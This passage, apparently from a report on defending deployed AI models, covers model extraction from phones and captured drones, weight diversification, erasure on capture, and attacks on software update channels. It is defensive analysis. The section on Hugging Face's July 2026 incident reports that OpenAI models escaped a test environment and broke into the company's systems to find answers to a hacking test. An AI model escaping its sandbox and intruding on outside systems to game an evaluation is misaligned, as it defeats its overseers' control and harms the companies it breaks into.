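VeilNN's advantage over retraining was modest. As the attacks became stronger, VeilNN's defence success fell from 56.92% to 35.29%, while retraining's fell from 44.29% to 29.83%. The paper claims an improvement of more than 33.16% over existing defences, but VeilNN did not beat retraining by that much at either end of this range. VeilNN may still be worth using, because altering a finished model should cost much less than training a new one.

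The result also depended on which model the attacker had. At one setting, attackers who had one device's version succeeded against other devices 45.51% of the time. Attackers who had the original model, from which VeilNN made all the versions, succeeded 80.03% of the time. A company that uses this method has to guard the original closely, because an intruder in its office network could undo much of the benefit without capturing any device.

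### Different weights, similar weaknesses

Two models can have very different weights and still make exactly the same mistakes. Oesch and colleagues give an example with two layers of a network. The first turns an input x into h = ReLU(Wx + b), where W and b hold the layer's weights and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second calculates z = Vh + c. Now rearrange the first layer's neurons with a matrix P, multiply each neuron's output by some positive number with a diagonal matrix D, and adjust the second layer to match:

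W′ = DPW, b′ = DPb, V′ = VPᵀD⁻¹

The first layer now produces DPh instead of h, because multiplying by a positive number before ReLU has the same effect as multiplying afterwards. The second layer reverses the change, since VPᵀD⁻¹DPh = Vh. Nearly every weight may be different, but the two networks produce the same output for every input, including adversarial ones.

This kind of change could still help against physical measurements. An attacker who studies a chip's power use usually has to average many measurements of the same calculation, which is harder if the device rearranges its weights each time it starts. Rearranging the weights would not protect a robot from an altered road sign.

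Separately trained models differ in what they calculate, but an adversarial example for one often fools another, because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to pick up similar patterns. In the VeilNN study, between 56% and 70% of attacks still carried over when each device had a separately retrained model, depending on the strength of the attack. Researchers have developed methods for training groups of models to have different weaknesses, but they designed these methods for systems that combine the models' answers. It is unclear how well the methods would protect a fleet in which each device runs only one model.

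The benefit of variety probably also shrinks as an attacker captures more devices. An attacker with several versions can look for an input that fools all of them, and that input is then more likely to fool the versions on other devices. Comparing versions may also reveal what the company changed. Zhang and colleagues vary the layers partly to prevent this, but their main results assume that the attacker works from one device. Oesch and colleagues want future studies to report how protection changes with the number of devices captured.

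Even if no attack worked on more than one version, a fleet with only a few versions would soon be exposed. Suppose there are ten equally common versions and an attacker captures devices at random. Capturing one device would expose 10% of the fleet. On average, capturing five would expose 41%, and capturing twenty would expose 88%. More versions would slow this down, but the manufacturer would have to test and update all of them. A maker of two thousand robots can test one model thoroughly but could hardly do the same for two thousand, and a badly tested robot is dangerous even if nobody attacks it.

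Varying the models also does not fix the other weaknesses that the devices share. For example, a different model in every camera would not have stopped the hackers who exploited poor security at the camera company Verkada in 2021 and gained access to 150,000 customers' live cameras.

### How companies protect models on phones

Phones offer the best public evidence on how companies protect models they hand to millions of people. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) examined 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran a model on the phone. Of these, 41% did not protect their models. The others used encryption, but the researchers extracted models from 66% of those apps with simple methods, because an app has to decrypt its model before using it.

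Many of the apps shared models, often because their makers had bought them from the same specialist suppliers. Eighteen of the extracted models were used in 347 apps. If one customer protects a supplier's model poorly, the model can leak and expose all the other customers, as happened with the DVD players. Some of these models recognised faces or checked that a live person was in front of the camera, so their weaknesses could help somebody get into another person's account.

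Later work found the same problem on a larger scale. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes one study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps and another that reused the models from 1,250 of 1,511 leading apps. It also notes that more advanced methods, such as reading a phone's memory or using side channels, often failed on real apps after working in the laboratory. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security on phones, likewise concludes that many published attacks depend on strong assumptions, but it judges existing defences to be partial and costly. The main danger on phones so far has been simple extraction, which many companies do little to prevent.

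Apple leaves many of its own models readable. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple's phones, tablets, computers and television boxes, and found 368 with weights that could be read without decrypting anything. The total counts some models more than once, because Apple puts the same files on different products. All 22 iPad files of one type, for example, were identical to the iPhone versions.

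The researchers tested three copies of Apple's Indian English spam filter, taken from different Apple systems, and found the same weaknesses in all of them. When they changed 20 text messages in ways that a reader would hardly notice, the filter changed its verdict on 13, and all three copies gave exactly the same results. The US English filter has a different architecture, but the same kind of change altered its verdict on 14 of 20 messages. This result is less certain because the researchers had to build a substitute for a missing part of the filter, but it suggests that even a different design may not remove a weakness.

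Agyemang and colleagues reported three other findings to Apple, including a crash, but did not report the readable weights. Apple replied that none of the three crossed a security boundary, which does not show whether it considers the readable weights a problem. Apple may see little reason to hide the weights, because most of the models are small and do one job, such as sorting messages or predicting when a battery should finish charging. The Indian English spam filter takes up only about 1.5 megabytes.

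### What an attacker would gain

Phones can now run more general models too. Huang and colleagues cite Google's Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, which can generate text and reason through problems. E4B needs roughly the computing power of a model with four billion weights, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has about 700 times as many weights as that. A phone model can summarise a message or answer an everyday question, but it is very unlikely to be able to break into a hardened company network by itself, which OpenAI's strongest models did in the British test. Gemma's weights are also free to download, so nobody needs to steal them from a phone.

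The models in cars and drones are harder to compare with the strongest models because they mainly interpret sensor data and choose how to move. Tests of programming or general knowledge are therefore poor measures of their ability. A stolen driving model might save a competitor a great deal of work, but it would not help a thief find flaws in software. A car has room and electricity for a bigger computer than a phone does, while a small drone is limited by the weight it can carry. A leading general model is far too large for the computers in any of these devices.

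When someone extracts a model from a device, the model's owner may lose less from the theft itself than from what the attacker can learn about other devices that run the same model. An attacker with the model from a fleet of robots can search in private for a sign that every robot misreads. An attacker with a bank app's face-recognition model can look for an image that the model mistakes for another customer. Both attacks can work even if the stolen model is far less capable than the best models.

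Freely available models make this harder to prevent. A company may download one, train it further for its own devices and keep the result secret, but an attacker can download the same original without capturing a device. In the VeilNN tests, attackers did much better when they knew the original. Those numbers may not apply here, because further training may change a model more than VeilNN does, but the research on partly hidden models also found that a public original helps attackers. A company that wants its devices to have different weaknesses would probably do better to start with a model that outsiders cannot download, but that would usually cost more.

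## What captured drones and military equipment show

Armies expect to lose equipment to the enemy, and they have planned for it far longer than the makers of phones and robots. They have planned best for the loss of cipher machines, which scramble messages. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a short secret that its users can change. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". A former official told the computer scientist Steven Bellovin that staff at the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to assume that the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin.

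### Why weights make a poor key

A cipher key is a string of random numbers, often short enough to write on one line, and is used only to encrypt and decrypt messages. Once an army issues a new key, the old one decrypts only messages that the enemy recorded earlier, and a captured cipher machine is worth little more than its parts.

Weights are valuable in themselves, and every device in a fleet usually holds the same ones. Replacing them takes more training and still leaves whoever took the old weights with a working model.

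A secret built into equipment can take years to replace. In 1976, the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew his MiG-25 fighter to Japan, where American specialists took it apart. The radar was much the same in every MiG-25, and new radio codes could not protect it. Soviet engineers had to design a better radar and refit the existing aircraft, work that continued into the 1980s.

Kerckhoffs's principle is still good advice for everything around the weights. A company can revoke a lost robot's radio keys and login credentials, and it can design its other protections so that they don't depend on the weights staying secret. If security cameras are safe only while nobody has studied their AI model, for example, one stolen camera puts all the others at risk.

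### The drone that Iran copied

In December 2011 Iran obtained an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth drone that the US Air Force operated for the Central Intelligence Agency. The US government at first denied Iran's claims, but President Obama later acknowledged the loss and asked for the aircraft back.

Iran and the United States have never agreed on how Iran got the drone. Iran said its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the drone and landed it. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the command link and then used false satellite signals to mislead the drone about its position. American officials blamed a malfunction. Iranian television showed a nearly complete aircraft with its underside covered, which counts against early news reports that Iran had shot it down but fits both governments' accounts. The capture may therefore have resulted from a takeover,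 as Iran says, or mostly from luck after a malfunction.

Iran later displayed two drones with the same flying-wing shape as the captured RQ-170, the Simorgh and the smaller Saeqeh. The first copy flew in November 2014, three years after the capture, and by 2019 Iran had reportedly built ten of a planned fifty Saeqehs. The Saeqeh differs substantially from the RQ-170, and some versions have a piston engine instead of a jet. The copies seem to fly, but no public evidence shows that Iran matched the sensors, software or ability to avoid radar that made the original valuable. Iran also said it had decoded the captured drone's stored data, and it broadcast video that it attributed to the aircraft, but outsiders could not tell how much of the data it had read.

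The loss did not make RQ-170s useless, since the United States was still flying them in 2026, during its intervention in Venezuela. The United States has copied Iranian equipment too. It reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed-136 to make its LUCAS attack drone, which a squadron had taken to the Middle East by December 2025.

Iran's slow pace is probably a poor guide to how quickly a model could be copied. Iran needed engines, materials, a factory and three years to copy an aircraft. Anyone who can read a weights file can copy it in minutes, and the copy is identical to the original.

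### A spy plane's keys and its software

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3E, a propeller aircraft that listened to radio and radar signals, and the American pilot landed the damaged plane at a Chinese air base. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and later returned the aircraft in pieces. The EP-3 Cryptologic Assessment Team, drawn from the NSA and the armed forces, then worked out what China could have learned. Its classified review, *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment* (2001), became public in 2017, from the documents Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. The aircraft carried both replaceable keys and software that was secret because of what it could do, and the team assessed the two separately, which makes the case especially useful here.

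The loss of the cipher equipment did little harm. Its designers had assumed that an enemy would eventually get hold of it. The crew erased the keys in all 16 cipher devices left on board, which the team considered completely effective. They also threw an estimated 95% of the printed keys and codebooks out of the aircraft and tore up some of the rest by hand. Tearing was not enough, because American experts showed that they could piece such scraps together. But within 15 hours of the landing, the United States had replaced every key on the aircraft except one.

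The exception was a worldwide key that let GPS receivers check whether a signal was genuine. Although the key was designed to be easy to replace, changing it for all 250,000 users took 11 days. During that time China could in principle have misled some of them about their position, though the team found no sign that it had. The United States had never replaced this key worldwide before, and the main lesson was to send out the next key in advance.

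The software was a more serious loss. Two portable computers held programs for recognising and analysing foreign signals, and one of them, a laptop, also held the source code, tutorials and sample signals. The crew tried to smash the equipment, but when the team repeated this on one computer in a laboratory, the hard drive was undamaged. Because the drives from both computers had come back from China shattered, the team believed that China had copied the data and then destroyed the drives. It rated the damage from the software as medium, meaning that the United States could recover with a concerted effort, and the damage from the cipher equipment as low.

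These ratings were provisional because the team had no full inventory, relied partly on the crew's memory, and finished its work only three months after the collision. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) cites a later report by the journalist Seymour Hersh that American officials did not understand the full extent of the loss until late 2008, when they picked up Chinese intercepts of US naval communications. Hersh did not explain why anyone linked those intercepts to the aircraft.

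By the team's timeline, the crew had 29 minutes between the collision and the landing, and another 26 before they left the aircraft. The team thought this was enough to throw out everything sensitive, and it mainly blamed poor training for the crew's failure to do so. Only one crew member had ever practised destroying equipment in flight, according to The Intercept, and the axe on board was too blunt for the job. Erasing the keys worked despite the chaos because the designers had built that function into the devices.

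A model's weights are more like the signal software than the keys, because the owner wants to keep the model's abilities secret. Weights also go out of date in a similar way. A new version of the laptop's software came out about every six months, and the one China got showed what American analysts could do in early 1999.

### Onboard computers in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, both sides search wrecked drones for useful parts and information. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence reported on the V2U, a Russian attack drone that picks its targets by image recognition. The drone's computer was built in China around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. The Jetson Orin is a small computing module for robots and cameras. United24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* described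 a Jetson in an upgraded Shahed.

In August 2026, investigators found a Jetson Orin computing module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71 Monochrome. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) said only that this may indicate the use of AI. This caution is sensible because a module shows that a weapon can run a model, but not which model it runs or whether anyone has read that model from the module.

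The most detailed findings came after a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation. Ukrainian officials said an operator had sent the drone towards the station and left its onboard software to choose the exact target, such as a propane tank. The drone's Jetson module was not encrypted, so investigators could view the terrain images it used for navigation and code showing what kinds of objects its makers had trained it to attack. Modules from intact test drones were also unencrypted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

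The evidence about the hardware is good. Reporters saw two wrecked drones and photographed the module inside each, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, according to The Insider. The evidence about what was stored on the modules comes from Ukrainian officials.

If the storage was readable, the weights probably were too, but none of these accounts says that Ukraine extracted a working model or used one in its own weapons. Ukraine might have had little reason to, because a model trained to find Ukrainian propane tanks would not be much use in its weapons. The list of targets is more useful because it shows defenders which sites need protection.

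On 6 December 2026, Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at a Russian drone developer, made a bolder claim. He told the state news agency TASS that his engineers had broken into the "brain" of the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses. Life.ru's *Сон разума* (2026) reports that they gained access to its protocols, software libraries and data. *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* (Миронов, 2026) reports that the engineers made the drone's computer fly simulated missions, in which it found and destroyed targets, until they understood how it worked.

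If this is true, Russia has run a captured drone's targeting software, which is more than Ukraine has reported doing. Nobody outside Russia appears to have confirmed it, and Kuzyakin's organisation develops drones, so it gains from looking skilled. He had also played down the Hornet's software in October. Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) reported his view that the drone used preset navigation and recognition algorithms rather than "smart" AI.

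Russian commentators still describe reuse as something for the future. In Lenta.ru's *В России высказались о копировании технологий США* (2026), the military analyst Yuri Knutov said the break-in would allow Russia to copy American technology. As of early December 2026, there is good public evidence from Ukraine that armies can recover the computers, but the claims that they have read the software are one-sided. There is no confirmed public case there of an army using a captured model in its own weapons, though an army would probably keep that secret.

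### How jamming puts better models at risk

A drone flown by remote control needs little onboard intelligence, so an enemy who captures one gets a camera, a radio and some flight software. But the enemy can jam its radio link, and both sides in Ukraine do this constantly. One response is to let the drone finish the attack by itself once the operator has picked a target. Machine vision was already in wide use for this by the summer of 2026.

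The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contact with an operator, so there was no command link to jam. But this also meant that their owner could not order them to stop or remotely erase the memory of one that came down intact, and might not even know whether a particular drone had exploded.

Jamming therefore pushes armies to move more decisions onto the drone, which puts a more capable model in a machine they expect to lose. Choosing a target without help is harder than following one a person has chosen. According to Life.ru, Kuzyakin thinks today's neural networks are still worse than people at making sense of a complicated scene. If he is right, armies will want better models on their drones as soon as the hardware can run them.

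An attack drone normally destroys itself and its secrets when it hits its target. But some fail to explode, and a large campaign uses so many that even a low failure rate gives the enemy a steady supply of unexploded drones.

One way to reduce the problem is to keep the capable computers at the base. Both armies can do this with some of their drones, which they fly on a long optical fibre that the enemy can't jam. But these drones have to carry the reel and can't fly beyond the fibre's length. The hardware on a drone also limits what can be lost. The smaller Jetson Orin modules have four to eight gigabytes of memory, enough for an image recogniser or a small language model but far too little for a leading general one.

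### Anti-tamper rules

Under an anti-tamper policy dating from 1999, the US Defense Department asks those in charge of a new weapon to identify the technology an enemy would most want, and to build in features that prevent or delay its extraction. Delay can be enough to protect an AI model. If the owner replaces the model every six months and extraction takes a year, the enemy always gets an old version.

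The policy has been hard to apply. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that officials could reach different conclusions about which technologies were critical, and that protection had raised costs or caused delays in some programmes. The expense of a tamper-resistant case is even harder to justify for a cheap drone if the computer inside costs a few hundred dollars and the army expects to lose the drone on its first flight.

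The missing encryption on the Russian modules was a more basic failure, because encrypting stored files takes very little effort. Russia may have neglected it during testing or decided that the model was not worth protecting. Encryption alone would not have solved the problem, because a drone that flies without contact with its operator has to carry its own decryption key, as a DVD player did.

### Erasure on capture

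If the weights in storage are encrypted, a device can make them unreadable by erasing a short key, which is much faster than overwriting gigabytes of weights. The EP-3E's crew did much the same with their cipher devices. A drone has no crew, so it has to detect its own capture and erase the key while it still has power. A fault that stops the warhead from exploding, such as a dead battery, may also prevent the erasure.

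It is safer to load the key just before launch into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. A dead battery then erases the key. But a brief power failure in flight would also make the drone lose its model, and this method doesn't protect a drone that comes down with its computer still running.

Devices can also erase themselves by mistake, because a hard landing, a repair or severe cold may set off a tamper sensor. Suppose a fleet of 2,000 devices has a false alarm rate of 0.1% per device per day. On average, two devices would erase themselves each day, or about 730 a year. If the enemy captures a hundred a year, false alarms would disable about seven times as many devices as the enemy captures. An erased delivery robot needs a visit from a technician, but an aircraft that depends on its model may crash.

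The enemy may also set off the eraser deliberately. If a drone treats a long loss of radio contact as a sign of capture, a jammer could wipe every drone within range. Designers could require a second sign, such as an opened case, before the drone erases anything. That would prevent most false alarms but give a careful enemy more chances to avoid triggering the eraser.

### Less capable versions

An owner can also send a less valuable version into the field. The Soviet Union sold many foreign customers T-72 tanks with weaker armour than those of its own army. Similarly, the review of the EP-3E found that the mission had not needed all the laptop's capabilities, and recommended removing source code from software in the field and supplying programs suited to each mission.

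The same advice would work for many models. A drone that only has to recognise ships does not need a model that can also write software or plan a campaign. An enemy that captures a smaller model without those abilities cannot extract them from it.

But a weaker model may also make worse decisions. Tom's Hardware reported that the Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. A better model might not have prevented this, but the case shows how dangerous a mistake can be. Allies who buy a reduced version may also ask for the full one, especially if they face the same jamming as the army that has it. If the owner makes the smaller model by distilling the larger one, the two may share weaknesses, so a captured export version could help the enemy counter the owner's own drones.

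### What a hundred captures would yield

Suppose each captured device has a 2% chance of yielding its model. The number is made up, like those in the earlier calculations for sites. If the captures are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred devices yields its model is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The chance passes 50% at the 35th capture.

But captures of identical devices are not independent, because the enemy's engineers face the same chip, software and protection each time. A method that gets past the protection on one device will work on nearly every later one, and engineers who have failed on the first ten will probably fail on the eleventh. The 2% may mostly reflect the owner's doubt about whether the design is sound, in which case further captures raise the overall risk less than independent attempts would.

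Suppose there is a 10% chance that the design has a weakness that would let engineers extract the model from one captured device in five. The chance of extracting it from a single captured device is again 2%. But after a hundred captures, the chance of having extracted the model is only about 10%, because if the design has no weakness, the enemy can't extract the model however many devices it captures.

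Learning has the opposite effect. Engineers who ruin one device may discover how to avoid ruining the next, and they can combine undamaged parts from several wrecks. If the chance of success starts at 2% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each capture, the chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 23rd capture. If it stayed at 2%, that would happen at the 35th.

| Assumption | 1 capture | 10 captures | 100 captures |
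|---|---|---|---|
| Independent captures, 2% each | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% chance of a weak design that yields the model in one capture out of five | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| 2% chance of a design that yields the model every time | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Chance starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 points with each capture | 2% | 22% | 99.9% |

The Russian modules fit none of these rows. They have no encryption, so the main obstacle to reading them is physical damage, which varies from one crash to the next. If the storage survived in 30% of wrecks, ten wrecks would give investigators a 97% chance of finding at least one they could read. The calculation for independent captures therefore works best for devices with almost no protection, though their owners can expect the data to be read without calculating the odds.

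For a well-protected device, the owner can learn more by attacking its own equipment than by counting its losses. In the example with a 10% chance of a weak design, that chance falls to about 1.2% if the owner gives ten devices to testers as skilled as the enemy and every attack fails. If the testers succeed, the owner learns of the weakness before the enemy does and can still change the design or put a less valuable model on the devices it sends out.

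## Update channels that reach every device

Someone who controls a drone fleet's update channel can change every drone at once without going near any of them, while an enemy who captures drones has to take them one at a time. The owner can't simply close the channel, because it also carries repairs and better models.

The chance of a takeover depends mainly on how many update channels there are and how well their owners guard them, while the damage depends on how many devices each channel reaches. If a company adds 50,000 robots to a channel that already serves 50,000, the possible damage doubles, but the chance of a takeover hardly changes, except that the larger fleet is a more attractive target. If the company instead adds a supplier that can send its own updates to the same robots, the chance of a takeover goes up even though the fleet is no larger.

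### How a signed update works

An update starts as source code, the text that programmers write. A build server combines it with libraries, which are ready-made code from outside, and turns everything into a file that devices can run. For a device with an AI model, the update may also include new weights. The company computes the file's fingerprint, signs the fingerprint with its signing key, and puts the file and signature on a download server.

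Each device holds a public key that matches the signing key. The public key can check signatures but can't make them, so an attacker who reads it from a captured device still can't sign updates. The device downloads the update, computes the fingerprint itself and checks it against the signature. If they match, it installs the update.

If someone alters the file on the download server or on its way to the device, the fingerprint no longer matches and the device rejects the update. But the signature doesn't protect against changes made before signing. If an intruder controls the build server, the company will sign the intruder's code. Someone who steals the signing key can sign anything but still needs a way to deliver it. Oesch and colleagues advise that no device should be able to sign updates for the fleet, because an attacker who captured one device could then take over the rest.

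Some companies don't check everything their programs download. Between April and July 2026, hackers repeatedly altered files on the update servers of AOMEI, which makes a backup program for Windows. Each change lasted only minutes and redirected the program to malware (Martin and Greig (2026), in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates*). The program relied on these files to determine what to download and had no way to check that they were genuine, according to Santharam, Kumar and Somasundaram (2026), in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise*. AOMEI at first blamed someone intercepting the updates in transit. The hackers attacked at least twice more after the first warning.

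RAND's security levels address the theft of weights and leave out their integrity, meaning protection against unauthorised changes. Many of the guards and access controls that help prevent theft would also help prevent tampering, but a high security level does not show that a developer's updates are safe.

### Whom past attacks reached and whom they targeted

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Attackers whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence got into the company's build system and added a backdoor, a hidden way in, to Orion during the build. SolarWinds signed the compromised software and began sending it to customers in March 2020. The attack became public only in December.

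Nearly 18,000 SolarWinds customers received an update containing a backdoor, according to the US Government Accountability Office (*SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*). The attackers broke into far fewer. Anne Neuberger, then at the White House, counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, MeriTalk reported. SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers had used the backdoor against fewer than 100 customers. Many others had never installed the update or had installed it on isolated networks, where the backdoor could not contact the attackers (The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*).

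An attack on the Taiwanese computer maker ASUS, made public in 2019, was even more selective. ASUS's genuine servers sent about 500,000 computers a tampered program with a genuine signature. The program attacked only the roughly 600 computers whose identifying numbers it carried, according to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019).

Spies have good reason to leave most machines alone, because each additional break-in increases their risk of discovery. The owner of a fleet therefore can't conclude much from seeing nearly all its devices work normally.

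The attackers behind NotPetya, by contrast, wanted to cause damage. In June 2017 they used the update servers of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to send malware that made computers unusable. It spread from M.E.Doc's customers through company networks to other countries. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion, and the American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The number of M.E.Doc customers was a poor predictor of the damage, because their computers could infect others that had never run the program.

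Someone using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include, without having to break in. They contributed useful work for about two years, became one of the project's maintainers and then released the backdoored versions in early 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on his test machine were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to the new version. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux, and nobody has found a victim. The early discovery owed a lot to luck, since few people would have investigated such a short delay.

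More recently, hackers took control of updates for the text editor Notepad++ by compromising a server at its hosting company. They kept control from June to December 2025 and were probably working for the Chinese state, according to TechRadar's *Notepad++ hit by suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers*. Securelist, a research site of the security company Kaspersky, counted about a dozen targeted machines, whose owners included a government organisation in the Philippines and a financial institution in El Salvador. Kaspersky (2026) warned that the attackers replaced their malware and servers about once a month, so anyone who looked only for the October version could have missed an earlier infection.

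| Case | Who received the bad update | Whom the attackers singled out |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | M.E.Doc's customers, then other companies | Nobody in particular |
| ASUS, public in 2019 | About 500,000 computers | About 600 computers |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Nearly 18,000 customers | About 100 organisations |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Mainly users of test versions of Linux | No known victims |
| Notepad++, 2025 | Unknown | About a dozen machines |

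### Two attacks near OpenAI's signing keys

The most relevant recent case for AI companies began on 31 March 2026, when attackers published malicious versions of Axios, a programming library. These versions were available for less than three hours. Programmers download Axios more than 100 million times a week, or about 1.8 million times every three hours, but many of the downloads while the malicious versions were up would have been of older, clean versions. Google Cloud attributed the attack to North Korea.

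During those hours, the automated process that signs OpenAI's Mac apps, including ChatGPT, downloaded and ran the malicious version. The process had access to the signing certificate, which identifies an app as OpenAI's. OpenAI concluded from the order of events that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway (OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026)).

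About six weeks later, a malicious version of another library, TanStack, infected two OpenAI employees' computers. The malware stole some credentials from code repositories the two could access, which also held the signing certificates for OpenAI's Windows, Mac, iPhone and Android apps. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the company replaced all the certificates and found no sign that anyone had misused them or altered its software. OpenAI had begun adding stronger protections after the first attack, but those two computers did not have them yet. The same campaign also tampered with packages from the French developer Mistral AI, according to The Hacker News.

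Neither attack reached OpenAI's weights, as far as the company could tell. But both came close to those certificates, which a thief could have used to make malware look like a genuine OpenAI app. That could have been more useful for a takeover than the weights.

Both times, OpenAI waited about 30 days before fully revoking the Mac certificate, because revoking it at once could have stopped people from opening apps they had just downloaded. In the meantime, OpenAI had arranged for Apple to approve no more software signed with the old certificate. By default, Macs block newly downloaded apps that Apple hasn't approved, so a new malicious app signed with the stolen certificate would have been blocked unless the user chose to ignore the warning.

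### The CrowdStrike outage

An accident in 2024 showed that an update can reach millions of computers in little more than an hour. On 19 July the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon program, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, so an average of more than 100,000 computers crashed for every minute it was available. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

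The repairs took much longer, because many of the crashed computers could no longer receive a corrected file and somebody had to restart them by hand. A company with two thousand delivery robots could face the same problem. If each robot needed an hour of a technician's time, twenty technicians would need two and a half weeks to fix them all.

The faulty file left the data intact and made the problem obvious within minutes. An attacker with the same access could have done more harm by erasing the disks, or by keeping the computers running and using them to spy on their owners.

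### What Hugging Face said about its July 2026 incident

Many companies download models from Hugging Face and build them into their own products. If an intruder replaced a popular model with a sabotaged version, everyone who downloaded it afterwards would receive that version. A break-in at Hugging Face could therefore have effects similar to a tampered update.

An intruder was active in Hugging Face's systems from 9 to 13 July 2026. In its first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said the intruder had got in through the systems that process datasets and had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer or partner data. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or apps on its site, and said it had verified that its own software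 packages were clean. It rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment and were looking for answers to a test of hacking ability. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models had reached the internet through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that companies use to store and distribute software packages.

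The outcome is only modest evidence that Hugging Face protects its public models well, because these intruders apparently wanted answers and had no reason to alter anyone's model. Finding no evidence of tampering is also weaker than verifying that every file is unchanged. Developers can rely less on the site by signing their models before uploading them, but this helps only if users check the signatures when they download the models.

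### One channel or ten

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one update channel serves 100,000 devices and has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year. The expected loss is 1,000 devices a year, averaged over 99 years with no loss and one in which the owner loses all 100,000.

The owner could instead divide the fleet among ten independent channels with 10,000 devices each. If each channel also has a 1% chance of compromise, the expected loss is still 1,000 devices. Losing all of them now takes ten separate compromises in the same year, with a probability of 0.01^10, or one in a hundred billion billion. But the chance of losing at least one channel rises to

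1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

The chance of losing two or more is only about 0.4%, so the owner would rarely lose more than 10,000 devices at a time.

Splitting the channel makes sense if a large loss is disproportionately bad, for instance if the owner has enough technicians to repair 10,000 robots but not 100,000. It is a mistake if compromising even one channel would be a disaster, as it might be with armed drones. A customer with one device has no reason to prefer either design, because its own risk is 1% either way.

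Ten channels also cost more to guard than one. If the owner spreads the same security staff over all ten and each channel's risk rises to 2%, the expected loss doubles to 2,000 devices and the chance of losing any devices rises to 18%.

The antivirus maker eScan had partly divided its update channel among regional servers when someone tampered with one of them in January 2026. The malicious update went to customers who used the affected servers, according to Darktrace's *How a compromised eScan update enabled multi-stage malware and blockchain C2*. Separate download servers can limit this kind of attack, but they would not have helped SolarWinds, because intruders tampered with its program before it reached any download server.

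Requiring several signatures lowers the risk much more. Suppose the company keeps three signing keys in different places, each with a 1% chance of compromise, and the devices install an update only if at least two of the keys have signed it. An attacker then needs exactly two keys or all three:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

The expected loss falls from 1,000 devices a year to about 30. The company could lower the risk further by using only two keys and requiring both, but then losing either one would stop all updates. If each key also has a 1% chance of being lost in a year, the chance that updates stop is about 2%. With three keys, any two of which are enough, that chance is again about 0.03%.

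### Suppliers in common

These calculations assume that the channels and keys are independent, but they often share suppliers. In the next table's rows marked "half the risk shared", half of the 1% comes from a supplier whose compromise would expose every channel or key at once.

| Arrangement for 100,000 devices | Chance of losing any | Chance of losing all | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
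| One channel, one key | 1% | 1% | 1,000 |
| Ten channels, independent | 9.6% | Practically zero | 1,000 |
| Ten channels, half the risk shared | 5.4% | 0.5% | 1,000 |
| One channel, two of three keys, independent | 0.03% | 0.03% | 30 |
| One channel, two of three keys, half the risk shared | 0.5% | 0.5% | 510 |

With a shared supplier, the second and third keys reduce the risk by only about half. Ten channels no longer rule out losing the whole fleet, but they make it half as likely as a single channel does.

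In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit through a supplier's website. Several employees had to approve each transfer from Bybit's most secure wallet, but they all used the same website to do so, provided by a supplier called Safe{Wallet}. The hackers had compromised one of the supplier's developers and changed the website so that it showed the employees a normal transfer while they approved a different one. The altered code did not affect the supplier's other customers (Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*).

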